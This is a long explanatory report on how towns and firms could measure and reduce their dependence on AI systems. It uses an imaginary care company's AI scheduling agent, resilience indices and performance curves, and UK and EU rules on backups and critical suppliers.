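AI agents that take over organising tasks from people might also save lives. In the Chicago heatwave, many victims died alone, though the phones were presumably working. If a city's agent had rung every resident over 75 twice a day and sent a volunteer to anyone who didn't answer, some of the victims might have lived. No city has shown that this works, and in Berlin it would have failed because the phones were down. But neighbours and officials often can't organise such help in time, as the delays in Berlin showed.

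Bengio and colleagues argue more broadly that AI could improve the accuracy, speed and efficiency of disaster forecasting, monitoring and response, and could support governments when their staff are overwhelmed. It could also help detect disease outbreaks and find security holes in software before criminals do. In 2025, one of Google's AI agents reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting a hole it had found.

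An AI tool that finds security holes can help attackers as much as defenders, and it's uncertain which side will gain more. AI could also help with disaster response, but some of its benefits there are difficult to confirm. Forecasts are easy to check against what happened, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI map of flood damage sent rescuers to the right street, or whether a machine-translated warning persuaded a family to leave.

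Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by what they do about a shock. Some make it less likely or less severe, some keep essential functions going during it, some restore normal service, and others change society so that the next shock does less damage. A hurricane forecast mostly helps with the first two.

They found little concrete evidence that such measures work against AI's own risks, though research on other kinds of disaster suggests that preparation helps. Funding is also short. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in small grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

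After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, for example, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Improving one service may do little if the others it depends on are still disrupted.

For AI failures specifically, they list "human-in-the-loop" design as a way to keep critical functions going. They define this as having people review and approve a system's actions before it carries them out. But like Bainbridge's plant operators, the coordinator in the imaginary town could check the automated work every day and still be unable to take it over.

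### What would still work in an outage

Weather agencies could keep using DeepMind's hurricane model during a Google outage if they had prepared. In August 2026 the company released the code and the trained model as a free download. An agency that already has a copy can run it on its own computers, though it would still need fresh observations of the atmosphere and suitable chips. The free demonstration version runs in a Google cloud service, so it would probably fail too.

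If every AI weather model stopped, forecasters would still have the physics-based ones. The 2025 hurricane season partly tested this. The DeepMind model wasn't available for the first storms, and some other AI models didn't always arrive in time, but the National Hurricane Center still issued its forecasts. By DeepMind's figures, losing its model would shorten warnings by about a day on average. The loss could be greater for a storm like Isaias, but forecasts would only go back to being about as good as they were a few years ago.

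The care company in the imaginary town got rid of its old system when it bought the AI agent, but the National Hurricane Center (NHC) kept its old system running alongside the new one. That backup will last only as long as governments keep paying for both systems, and they have a reason to stop because an AI model can make a 15-day forecast in under a minute.

Chatbots and agents that run on a supplier's computers would stop working in an outage. Ordinary people would then lose most of the help they would get from AI in a disaster, such as translating an official notice, filling in a claim or finding a shelter with space. A translation program stored on a phone would work until the battery ran out.

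### Weighing routine gains against rare failures

An invented example shows when the gains are worth the risk. Suppose that a town without AI suffers 100 units of harm in an ordinary year, from problems such as missed appointments and late warnings. Once every 20 years, the systems it relies on fail badly, which adds 200 units. With AI, harm in an ordinary year falls to 80 units, but a bad failure adds 600 because people have fewer other ways of coping.

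The average harm per year is *r* + *L*/*n*, where *r* is the harm in an ordinary year, *L* is the extra harm from a large failure and *n* is the number of years between failures. This is 100 + 200/20 = 110 without AI and 80 + 600/20 = 110 with AI.

The tie disappears if failures become more or less frequent.

| Years between large failures | Average harm without AI | Average harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
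| 10 | 120 | 140 |
| 20 | 110 | 110 |
| 40 | 105 | 95 |

The severity of the failure matters as much. If it happened every 20 years but cost the town with AI 400 units, the town's average yearly cost would fall to 100 and AI would be the better choice. At 1,000 units, the average would be 130. If the town instead spent 5 units a year on backups that cut the cost of a failure from 600 to 300, its average would be 100, lower than that of the town without AI or the town with AI and no backups.

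Nobody knows how often large AI failures will happen, and accounting for this uncertainty makes AI look worse than people might expect. Suppose it's equally likely that failures come every 10 years or every 50. The yearly chance of failure is then either 10% or 2%, which averages 6%, or about one failure every 17 years. At that rate, AI is behind, 116 to 112, where lower is better. Averaging the 10 and 50 years instead gives one failure every 30 years, which would wrongly put AI ahead, 100 to about 107.

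Experience won't settle the question quickly either. If the chance of a large failure is 5% a year, a town has about a 36% chance of going 20 years without one. Such a town would see only the 20 units a year that AI saves and might reasonably decide that backups were a waste of money.

Even a correct average doesn't show how the harm is spread. Suppose 20 towns like this one have failures in different years. Each year, AI saves the towns a total of 400 units, which exactly covers the extra 400 units that the town with the failure loses because of AI. The other towns can send it carers and money. If all 20 towns use the same supplier and their systems fail in the same week, the average is still 110 units per town, but no town has carers to spare.

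The average also holds only if a town returns to normal after each failure. A bad enough failure might close the care company for good or drive away the last people who knew how to do the work. If a failure added 10 units of harm to every later year, after 60 years the added harm would equal the harm from the failure itself.

Deaths can't be reversed either, but they can result from avoiding AI as well as from depending on it. A family that drowns because a storm warning came a day late is as much a loss as a patient who dies from lack of insulin. A town that refused AI forecasts to avoid depending on them would be accepting the first kind of death to prevent the second. It can use the forecasts without making that choice because the old models still run, but the choice becomes unavoidable when a new system can pay for itself only by replacing the people who could do the work without it.

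## How resilience is measured

To repeat this calculation with real numbers, a town would need to measure what it lost in a failure. The best-known method comes from earthquake engineering. In *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities* (2003), Michel Bruneau and colleagues graphed how well a service worked over time and measured the loss from a failure as the area between full service and the actual level.

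### The performance curve

Let *Q*(*t*) be the percentage of normal service that people receive at time *t*. It stands at 100 before the shock, drops, and climbs back to 100 as the service recovers. The loss of resilience is the integral over time of the gap between 100 and *Q*(*t*):

loss = ∫ (100 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*

The integral runs from the shock to full recovery, and its unit is the percent-day. A service that runs 10% below normal for one day loses 10 percent-days.

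If a service recovers at a steady rate, the missing area is a triangle, so the loss is half the drop multiplied by the number of days it takes to recover. Suppose a failure cuts a town's home care to 40% of normal, and the service takes 10 days to recover. The loss is 60 × 10 / 2 = 300 percent-days. The table compares this town with one that has a manual fallback, one where neighbours help the service recover sooner, and one with both.

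| Town | Service falls to | Days to recover | Loss in percent-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback, no help | 40% | 10 | 300 |
| Manual fallback | 70% | 10 | 150 |
| Neighbours' help | 40% | 6 | 180 |
| Both | 70% | 6 | 90 |

Bruneau and colleagues called a shallow fall "robustness", which the fallback improves, and a quick recovery "rapidity", which the neighbours improve. The fallback does slightly better here, but the neighbours would match it if they cut the recovery to five days.

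Recovery from an AI outage would rarely follow a straight line, because an agent usually comes back all at once. In the imaginary town, the one coordinator can arrange 34 of the 200 daily visits, or 17%, until the agent returns on Friday morning. On a graph of service over time, the loss is a rectangle 83 percentage points deep and three days long, or 249 percent-days.

Researchers can also compare the recovery curves of two services to estimate how much one depends on the other. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) describes an analysis of recovery after a hurricane, which attributed 93% of the recovery of mobile phone masts, 89% for water systems and 77% for hospitals to the return of electricity. These figures may exaggerate dependence, because clearing a fallen tree from a road helps the water company and the power company at once. The same method could estimate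 how much a pharmacy depends on an AI agent, but only after outages long enough for researchers to plot the recovery.

### Who bears the loss

A care company that arranges only 80% of its visits for ten days loses 200 percent-days. The curve is the same whether every patient misses one visit in five or one patient in five gets no visits at all, but somebody is likely to die only in the second case.

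Silent failures make this problem worse. If the agent drops one patient out of 200, leaving them without a carer for eight weeks, the company still provides 99.5% of its normal service. The loss is 28 percent-days, so by this measure the failure is about a ninth as bad as the outage from Tuesday to Friday.

Averages can also hide long waits. Judging by the district authority's figures, the average wait for power in Berlin's blackout was roughly 78 hours, but nearly two-thirds of households waited 104 hours.

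*Census Tract-Level Power Outage Prediction and Sensitivity Analysis During Extreme Events* (2026) cites research on American census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people. Tracts with more low-income and minority residents suffered more from outages and took longer to recover. Two places that lose power for the same length of time can also recover very differently if only one has residents with savings and responsive officials.

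Drawing a separate curve for each group, such as patients who live alone, would help, but it requires a list of who is in the group, which officials in Berlin lacked. Separate curves would also still count only hours of service, leaving out losses that restoring service can't undo, including deaths during the outage.

### How researchers build community indices

A performance curve describes a failure that has already happened. To compare places beforehand, researchers combine ordinary statistics into an index. One of the most widely cited is the Baseline Resilience Indicators for Communities, or BRIC, which Cutter, Burton and Emrich introduced in *Disaster Resilience Indicators for Benchmarking Baseline Conditions* using counties in the south-eastern United States. The current version covers the whole country. The University of South Carolina's *Baseline Resilience Indicators for Communities*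 page explains how the researchers calculate it:

1. They collect 49 figures for each county, mostly from federal data, and turn them into rates, percentages, differences or averages.
2. They rescale each figure so that the least resilient county scores 0 and the most resilient scores 1.
3. They average the scores within six categories: social, economic, infrastructure, institutions, community capacity and environment.
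4. They add the six averages, which gives a total between 0 and 6.

Suppose a county has 12 civic organisations for every 10,000 people, the county with the fewest has 2 and the county with the most has 22. The first county's score on that item is (12 − 2) / (22 − 2) = 0.5.

The researchers average the items within each category, so an item counts for more when its category has fewer items. Community capacity has about six, including volunteering and civic organisations, and infrastructure has about nine, including high-speed internet. A county that went from worst to best on civic organisations would gain about 0.17 points, compared with about 0.11 for internet connections. In Britain, faster broadband was associated with less volunteering, so a place's infrastructure score could rise while its community capacity score fell.

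The rescaling matters more for the claim about AI, because an index that ranks places against each other can't detect a loss that happens everywhere unless researchers rescale the new figures against the old range. If every county lost half its civic organisations, the example county would still score 0.5, with 6 organisations against a low of 1 and a high of 11. The latest BRIC scores are also for 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

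Other indices measure vulnerability, so a high score is bad. Cutter and two other colleagues built the Social Vulnerability Index, or SoVI, from 42 variables. They used factor analysis, which finds variables that rise and fall together, to reduce these to 11 factors, and then added up the factors. A different index with the same name, the SVI, is simpler. It ranks every tract in the country by 15 census figures on subjects such as poverty, disability, language and transport, and adds up the ranks. A tract that is poorer than 90% of the others gets 0.9 for poverty, and the total runs from 0 to 15.

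Kyne and Aldrich (2020), in *Capturing Bonding, Bridging, and Linking Social Capital through Publicly Available Data*, argue that popular vulnerability maps show age, race and wealth well but reveal too little about social capital. Their index scores bonding, bridging and linking ties separately. *Social Capital Indices for Census Tracts, Zipcodes, & County Subdivisions*, a later data set, adapts their method to smaller areas and lists many of its inputs. Its counts of local groups include unions and fraternal organisations per 10,000 people. For linking ties, it uses the number of voting-age residents, the rate of political activity, and local, state and federal government employees per head.

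These figures cost little to collect and cover the whole country, but they measure relationships only indirectly. A town with a prison has many government employees, but its residents may not know any of them. If a woman's AI agent starts ringing the council for her, she may lose a linking tie, but the council has just as many staff. The later data set also lacked up to a fifth of the figures for some kinds of organisation, and its compilers filled the gaps with the rate for the whole county. Two districts with very different social lives can therefore have the same score.

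### Do the indices predict what happens?

In *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*, Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2016) tested BRIC, both vulnerability indices and two other resilience indices. They used more than 67,000 cases in which a disaster damaged a county in one of ten southern states between 2000 and 2012. For each index, they examined how its scores were related to property damage, deaths and official disaster declarations, after controlling for factors such as the number of people or the value of property at risk.

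| Index | Property damage | Deaths | Disaster declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIC | Opposite of expected | No clear link | Opposite of expected |
| Community Disaster Resilience Index | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| Resilience Capacity Index | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| SoVI | As expected | No clear link | As expected |
| SVI | As expected | As expected | Opposite of expected |

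None of the five passed all three tests. BRIC did worst, because counties rated as more resilient suffered more damage. The researchers estimated that a county one standard deviation above the average BRIC score had about 9% more damage. The reason is unclear. The researchers had allowed for richer counties having more to lose, and the result also held without that allowance.

Disaster declarations are the least reliable of the three tests because politics influences who gets one. Bakkensen and colleagues write in their summary that two indices explained declarations, but only SoVI's link was statistically significant.

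Even with the successful indices, the calculations explained only 4% to 10% of the variation in damage, and that includes the effect of the storm's strength. Using more measures didn't help either, as the Resilience Capacity Index, with 12, passed the same tests as the Community Disaster Resilience Index, with 75. The indices also disagreed about particular places. The county around Mobile, Alabama, was more resilient than its neighbours, less resilient or about the same, depending on the index.

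Damage and deaths mostly measure how badly a disaster hurts a place, so an index that fails to predict them might still predict how fast the place recovers. Gu, Dillard and Gerst tested this in *Assessment of community resilience frameworks*, using 1,716 American counties that had at least one disaster declaration over two decades. They followed population, employment and life expectancy before and after each disaster, then checked several common indices against the results. Complicated indices were not necessarily better than simple ones. The usual design, which groups figures into categories and then combines the categories, produced some counterintuitive links with recovery. An earlier paper by Gu, Dillard and colleagues (2025) also used eviction rates, which reveal more about poorer residents than a county's total population does.

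Social vulnerability indices are better at showing who will need help than how much property will be lost. *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?* (Rufat, Tate and colleagues, 2019) compared several indices with outcomes from Hurricane Sandy. The indices were best at explaining applications for housing assistance and poor at explaining property losses. This makes sense, because people who own little have little property to lose but are more likely to need somewhere to live.

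The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's National Risk Index now combines a resilience score based on BRIC with social vulnerability and expected yearly losses. *Beyond wind and rainfall* reports that a county's existing risk, as measured by the index, was a strong predictor of deaths in Hurricane Helene. This is encouraging, but places where officials expect heavy losses tend to have them, so the result can't show whether the resilience score helped predict the deaths.

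Some researchers measure resilience by asking residents about their community. In *Design and validation of a community resilience scale in contexts of adversity*, Alzugaray, Reyes-Reyes and colleagues (2026) reduced a long questionnaire to nine statements about how a community handles emotion, supports its members and acts together. They tested it on 1,077 people in Argentina and Chile, many of them students, with an average age of 24. Answers had little connection with how resilient people were as individuals, which suggests that having resilient members does not by itself make a community resilient. The researchers checked the scale only against other questionnaires, so nobody yet knows whether places that score well cope better in a flood.

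Aid organisations have measured resilience in individual communities. *Mapping the role of social capital in measured community resilience over time* (Hyun, Clercq-Roques and colleagues, 2025) used assessments of 296 flood-prone communities that graded 44 sources of resilience at the start and end of a five-year project. Of the kinds of resource assessed, which also included money and buildings, social capital had the most connections with the others. The people who reported the changes in grades also ran the projects, so they had some reason to see improvement. Still, assessing the same communities again after five years can show a decline across all of them, which a ranking would miss.

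### Measures designed for AI

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to the dangers of AI and sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as poverty or weak public services. Coping capacity covers what a country can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that make future harm less likely or less severe.

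The researchers tried out the framework on Australia, using public data on two threats, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. They counted the 97.1% of Australians who used the internet as a vulnerability, because it shows how much the country relies on digital services. In BRIC, fast internet raises a county's resilience score. Both approaches can be right, because an internet connection can deliver a flood warning but can also fail.

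Only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. Other evidence was weaker. For example, the table of results includes a B-minus that the chatbot Claude gave to Australia's plan for chemical and similar emergencies. The researchers didn't calculate an overall score, and they had trouble judging whether Australia was doing well because they hadn't defined an ideal level of resilience or collected comparable figures for other countries.

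The framework doesn't yet measure whether heavy reliance on AI weakens a society's ability to cope when systems fail. Both threats it covers involve attackers who misuse AI, and none of its indicators measures whether staff could work without AI. Gandhi and colleagues mention the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which cost Australia more than A$1 billion, only as background. They leave over-reliance and loss of skill to future work.

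Psychologists and computer scientists measure over-reliance one person at a time. Oh and colleagues used a questionnaire called LLM-D12 to help choose ten participants for a four-day break from chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs). They used only the questions about practical dependence, which are scored from 6 to 36, and left out those about emotional dependence. The participants scored between 16 and 30, with an average of 24. Another questionnaire, the LLM Dependence Scale, has a similar purpose.

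These scores are a poor guide to what would happen in an outage. The student who said she couldn't code without ChatGPT scored 26, the same as a private English teacher who had to work overtime. The teacher could still do the work, but more slowly, whereas the student had never learned to code. The lowest scorer used chatbots more than 20 times a day, while the teacher used them six to ten times. Ten people, all selected as heavy users, are too few to establish how good the questionnaire is, but their results show that its score, the amount of use and the ability to manage without AI are three different things.

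Adding up everyone's scores for reliance on AI wouldn't show how dependent a town is on it. An old man who has never used a chatbot would get the lowest possible score, even if an AI agent decides whether a carer visits him.

Financial regulators assess the resilience of services rather than of people or machines. Shelby (2026) explains in *The AI Resilience Gap* that British regulators require firms to list their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the longest or most extensive disruption that would be tolerable. Firms must then show that they could stay within these limits in a severe but plausible emergency.

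An impact tolerance shows when a disruption has lasted too long, which the total loss under a performance curve does not. Losing a whole service for one day and losing a tenth of it for ten days both come to 100 percent-days, but the one-day outage endangers a patient who can go without a visit for only 12 hours. With a 12-hour tolerance, the company would know it had failed that patient, however small the total loss.

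But a tolerance expressed only in hours doesn't catch silent failures. Shelby gives the example of an AI model that decides who gets a loan. As the lender's customers change, the model's decisions get steadily worse, yet it processes every application on time, so the firm records no disruption. Shelby wants firms to check the answers as well as the uptime, and to decide beforehand how wrong the answers must be before the service counts as having failed. A care company could set a similar limit, such as no patient dropping off the list for more than a day, but it would still need a second list to find out whether this had happened.

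### What a measure of AI dependence would record

The care company could estimate its losses before an outage if it knew three things: whether it had a manual fallback that staff had rehearsed, how long it would take to switch over, and how much of the work those staff could do. Suppose nothing gets done for *s* days while the company switches over, and staff can then handle *c*% of normal work. In a three-day outage, the loss in percent-days is:

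100*s* + (100 − *c*)(3 − *s*)

If the one coordinator needs a day to find out who the patients are and can then arrange 17% of visits, the loss is 100 + 83 × 2 = 266. If the company instead rehearses once a year, can switch over in six hours, and has three people who can each arrange 40 visits a day, together 60% of the total, the loss is 25 + 40 × 2.75 = 135, about half as much.

The first measure of a town's resilience would be the share of essential functions, such as home care, prescriptions and benefit payments, that have a rehearsed fallback. Officials would need to ask companies when they last rehearsed, since almost any company can produce a plan. Companies should also test their staff's ability by having them work for a morning without AI, since people's own estimates would be a poor substitute.

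Contact among neighbours isn't in the formula because it mostly affects who bears the loss. A useful figure would be the share of people living alone who speak to someone on most days. It would give a rough idea of how soon anyone would notice a missed visit in a silent failure.

There appear to be no public statistics on what share of a town's essential functions has a rehearsed fallback, or how long the switch takes. British financial firms have to work out something similar for their own services, but the results are mainly for the firms and their regulators. Governments count how many people work as carers or pharmacists, but not how many could do the job without software. The best evidence on that comes from small studies, such as those of doctors in Poland and Norway. Measuring dependence would require data on both how prepared each sector is and how people use AI products. Gandhi and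 colleagues point out that governments are well placed to collect the first, while AI companies can see the second.

Contact among neighbours is the one item governments ask about, though not in enough detail. The United States adds questions on civic life to its Current Population Survey, which is mainly about work. The National Academies' *Civic Engagement and Social Cohesion* (2014) found that the data couldn't be used to describe individual communities and were often too infrequent or too late to show trends. A national average could fall without anyone knowing which towns had changed, or whether those towns had handed their arrangements to AI.

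## Technical backups, manual fallbacks and the rules that require them

A town can prepare to lose its AI systems without first measuring how much it depends on them. The imaginary care company, which arranges 200 visits a day with one coordinator and an AI agent, has options ranging from keeping a printed list to doing some jobs without AI. To compare their costs, suppose a day of one person's time costs the company £200.

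### Written procedures and drills

The cheapest backup is a printed list of patients with their addresses, medicines, usual carers and key-holders, plus a page on how to plan the round from it. Updating the list for an hour a week costs about £1,300 a year, and a yearly drill in which three people work from it for a day adds £600. The list helps whatever the cause of the outage. It can also serve as the second list needed to spot a silent failure, unless somebody printed it from the agent. However, a burglar who found it would know which old people live alone and who has their keys.

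Hospitals have used this kind of backup for years. Many keep paper forms, and often a read-only copy of patients' records, for when the main computer system goes down. Ethan Larsen and colleagues (2018) searched three years of safety reports from an American hospital group and found 76 that involved such downtime. In 46% of these, staff had not followed the downtime procedure or did not have one. The reports show that staff may not follow the procedures when they need to, but they can't show how often the procedures work, because people write safety reports when something has gone wrong.

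In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked the files on infected computers, disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it with local organisations. At first it was unclear who should lead the response. Some staff communicated by WhatsApp on their own phones.

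Written plans may not prevent deaths when computers are down for weeks. US law requires hospitals to plan how to keep working in such an emergency, but the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks raised the death rate among older patients already in hospital from about 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. These attacks can also disable laboratories and scanners, so they probably do more harm than a care company would face from losing only its AI agent.

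Drills seem to help. Edbert Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed 21 studies of how hospitals train staff for incidents with many casualties and found that drills taught staff the plan and exposed problems such as poor communication, but the studies were too weak to support firm conclusions. A drill also tests only what its organisers think of. If the care company holds one on a quiet Wednesday with the agent still running, staff may use the agent to look up a missing phone number without realising that they couldn't do so in a real failure.

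### A second supplier

A second AI supplier can take over within minutes and needs no extra staff. It helps if the first supplier has an outage or withdraws the service. But it doesn't help if both suppliers run in the same cloud and the cloud fails, or if everyone else switches to the same backup.

A backup AI agent also needs the information and settings the first one used. Slater-Robins (2026), in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, says that besides its software and data, a firm may now have to recover things such as the instructions it has written for its AI and the settings that give the AI access to other systems. A firm can keep copies of those, but it can't repair a supplier's model. Suppose the care company's agent has learned over three years that one patient won't open the door before ten. If only the first supplier holds that note, the backup agent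 may send a carer at eight.

Participants in discussions summarised in the Bank of England's *summary of ai roundtables feb 2026* (2026) expected switching to become harder as firms build AI agents into their core work. Shelby recommends avoiding features that only one supplier offers and putting a layer of software between a firm's programs and the model, so that engineers can replace the model without rewriting the rest. This approach costs money at the start and means giving up some of the best features.

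Some firms avoid having to switch to a backup by using several suppliers all the time. Form3, which processes payments for banks, spreads its services over several cloud companies at once, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Its chief legal officer, who has an interest in promoting the firm, presented this as a strength. But the arrangement does avoid the common problem of finding out during an emergency that the backup doesn't work.

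Surviving the loss of a supplier also requires spare capacity. If a firm divides its work equally among *n* suppliers, each can run at no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity. With two suppliers that limit is half, so the firm pays for twice the capacity it needs. With three it is two-thirds, so the firm pays for one and a half times what it needs. Three suppliers are cheaper in this respect, but the firm has to maintain three sets of connections.

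A second supplier can catch some silent failures if both agents plan the round and somebody checks where the plans differ. Both agents would still miss a patient whom a clerk had left off the register. If the plans differ every day over trivial matters, the coordinator may stop checking.

### A model on the premises

The care company could instead keep a smaller model on its own computer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have become more sophisticated since July, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November. A local model would keep working during a supplier's outage, a ban on its service or a broken internet connection, and would change only when the company changed it. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a group that advises the Bank complained that outside suppliers change their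 systems at short notice, which they saw as a risk that many firms share.

The company would need a suitable computer and somebody to maintain it. A model that can draft a letter may not be able to plan 200 visits, so the company might use it only to sort patients by urgency. The patient records would also have to be on the same computer, because the model couldn't reach records in the cloud if the internet was down.

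Card payments in the Nordic countries work on a similar principle. When a customer pays by card, the shop's terminal normally asks the customer's bank to approve the payment. In offline mode, the terminal checks the card and PIN itself, stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns. Someone has to bear the loss if the account turns out to be empty, so banks and shops limit the amounts. Norway's domestic card system has such a backup mode. In Sweden, the central bank, the Riksbank, set 1 July 2026 as the target date for offline card payments for food, medicine and fuel. Customers pay as they always do, so they don't need to learn anything new. But a backup can fail at a point its designers didn't consider. In July 2021, a ransomware attack that came through a software supplier closed hundreds of Coop supermarkets in Sweden because the tills stopped working, and customers couldn't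 pay by any method.

### Staff who keep practising

If neither the machine nor its supplier is available, people have to do the work themselves. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026), a RAND commentary, proposes training and other programmes to keep a reserve of people with essential skills even after AI has improved the work.

His warning is COBOL, a programming language that many government systems still use but few beginners learn. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep their unemployment benefit systems running. Retired workers can therefore serve as a reserve, at least once, but states may have to depend on them if nobody trains their successors. The parallel is imperfect because the old machines were still there in 2020 and only needed repair,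 whereas a care company that loses its agent needs people to do the agent's job.

Price also argues that a forecast can cause a shortage even if it is wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Radiologists are still in demand a decade later. If medical schools had taken his advice, there would now be too few. Young people may also decide not to spend years training for a job they expect to disappear.

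Airlines have gone further than most industries in making people practise. Since 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including a departure, an arrival and a flight with unreliable speed readings. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the plane's position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, but the result fits Bainbridge's argument that people who only supervise a machine lose track of what it is doing.

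The care company should therefore practise planning rounds by hand as well as filling in the forms. If the coordinator and two carers each spent one day a month planning part of the next day's round, while the agent planned all of it, this would cost £7,200 a year. If they worked from the patients' own files, they could also check their list against the agent's. The three of them can plan 120 visits in a day, so they would take two months to cover everyone. That is too slow to protect a patient who needs insulin, but a weekly check that every name on the register appears in the agent's plan would take a few minutes.

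Airlines can insist on practice because a pilot who fails the test can't fly. Care coordinators aren't licensed this way, so their practice day would be the first thing cancelled in a busy month.

### Work kept free of AI

The most expensive option is to keep all the work with people. Keeping four more coordinators on duty every day would cost the care company £292,000 a year, or £4 per visit. The company would be safe from outages and could spot many silent failures. But people make mistakes too, and patients would lose whatever the agent did better, such as rearranging the round at three in the morning.

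Keeping AI out is also hard. Shelby notes that AI often enters a firm unrecorded, either inside a product the firm has bought or because one team has added it. A company could have five human coordinators and still depend on an AI agent at the outside firm that answers its phones.

Cash is one backup that societies keep for when other payment methods fail. About one in ten purchases in Swedish shops is in cash, and Norway strengthened customers' right to pay with it in October 2024. But cash is useful in an emergency only if people have some at home, shops keep change, and someone still refills the cash machines. Everyday use pays for all this, so a method that people stop using day to day may not be available in an emergency. Similarly, a doctor's surgery that wanted to keep a receptionist for emergencies would do better to have her answer the phone every morning than to write her into a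 plan.

### What European and British rules demand

Banks and insurers face the strictest rules about backups. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems, report serious incidents, test their continuity plans at least once a year and plan how they would leave any supplier that an important function depends on. European regulators also oversee the sector's most important suppliers. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, mainly in cloud, data and telecoms, and included no specialist AI laboratory.

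Britain achieves much the same result by requiring firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, such as paying out a pension. Firms must also list everything each service depends on. The transition period ended in 2025.

Neither regime has separate requirements for AI, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' behaviour, has said that it won't write any because the technology changes within months. Shelby explains that under DORA an AI system that supports a financial service counts as information technology like any other. In Britain it counts as one of the things the service depends on. So a bank that uses an AI model to check payments already has to know how it would manage without the model. Shelby suspects that many firms haven't worked this out, because different teams look after continuity and the fairness and accuracy of AI, and they rarely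 share a list.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, concerns whether a system is safe and fair, though it mentions technical backups as one way to make high-risk systems robust. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main duties for those systems until December 2027 and, for AI built into products, until August 2028. An AI system could meet all of these duties and still be a firm's only way to do an essential job.

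Tests that only check whether a service is running miss wrong answers. Shelby therefore proposes that firms run test cases with known answers through the system, watch for changes in the kind of data it receives, and switch to the fallback when errors pass a set limit. Firms would also sort their AI systems by importance and ease of replacement. The most dangerous are the very important ones with no substitute.

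His examples show how a safe arrangement can become dangerous without anybody deciding that it should. A bank whose chatbot answers customers is reasonably safe while its call centre has enough staff to take over. If the bank cuts those staff to save money, its plan still lists the call centre as the fallback, but the call centre can no longer cope. He calls such a fallback "fictional". A payments firm has the same problem if it replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious transactions with an AI model and then deletes the rules. These cases are invented, and nobody has yet tested the scheme in a real firm. He also concedes that gradual errors are much harder to check for when the model belongs to a supplier who can change it without notice.

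British financial firms increasingly rely on such suppliers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that matter most to firms, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they knew their suppliers' systems deeply, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on assurances and contracts. Forty percent rated their dependence on critical suppliers a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within three years.

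A single firm can do little about a supplier that the whole industry uses, so British law lets the Treasury name "critical third parties" whose services regulators then oversee. The Treasury was slow to use this power. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported in April that a committee of MPs had criticised it for not committing to name major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year. The Treasury named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July, and added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others in November.

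None of the nine mainly develops AI models, although Google and Microsoft sell AI as well as cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore outside this oversight, even though an outage at either could affect many British banks at once. The oversight covers only particular services, and the Treasury expects the list to stay short. According to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*, firms still have to make their own plans in case a named supplier fails.

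The Bank of England's 2027 resilience stress test will include threats from the most advanced AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will focus on sophisticated cyberattacks and the disruption they cause, rather than the loss of an AI service that staff use every day. A bank could therefore do well even if none of its staff could assess a loan by hand.

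### Are backups worth the money?

Critics of such requirements can point out that backups cost money every year and may never be used. The requirements can also slow down useful changes. At the Bank's roundtables, some participants said that contracts with AI suppliers took longer because the suppliers didn't know the rules that financial firms must follow, and that the delay had drawbacks. If paperwork delays a care company's agent by a year, its patients also wait a year longer for any help the agent would give them.

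The care company's cost depends on how much protection it wants. The table covers a hypothetical three-day outage, during which the company would normally arrange 600 visits. As before, the unprepared coordinator spends the first day finding out who the patients are. With the list, she can start at once. With two trained colleagues, she spends a quarter of the first working day getting everyone started.

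| Preparation | Cost per year | Visits missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 532 |
| Printed list | £1,300 | 498 |
| Printed list and monthly practice for three people | £8,500 | 270 |
| Five coordinators on duty every day | £292,000 | 0 |

On the number of visits saved, the critics have a point. Monthly practice saves 228 more visits than the list alone. Saving each of those extra visits costs about £160 if such an outage happens every five years, and about £630 if it happens every 20 years. That is far more than a visit normally costs, so keeping five coordinators only for this purpose would not be worth the money.

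But missed visits aren't equally harmful, since most patients can go three days without a bath but a few need insulin every day. With the list, the coordinator can send carers to the 34 most urgent patients on Tuesday morning, which prevents most of the danger for £1,300 a year. The practice also makes it easier to cover for her when she is ill and less risky to switch off a faulty agent.

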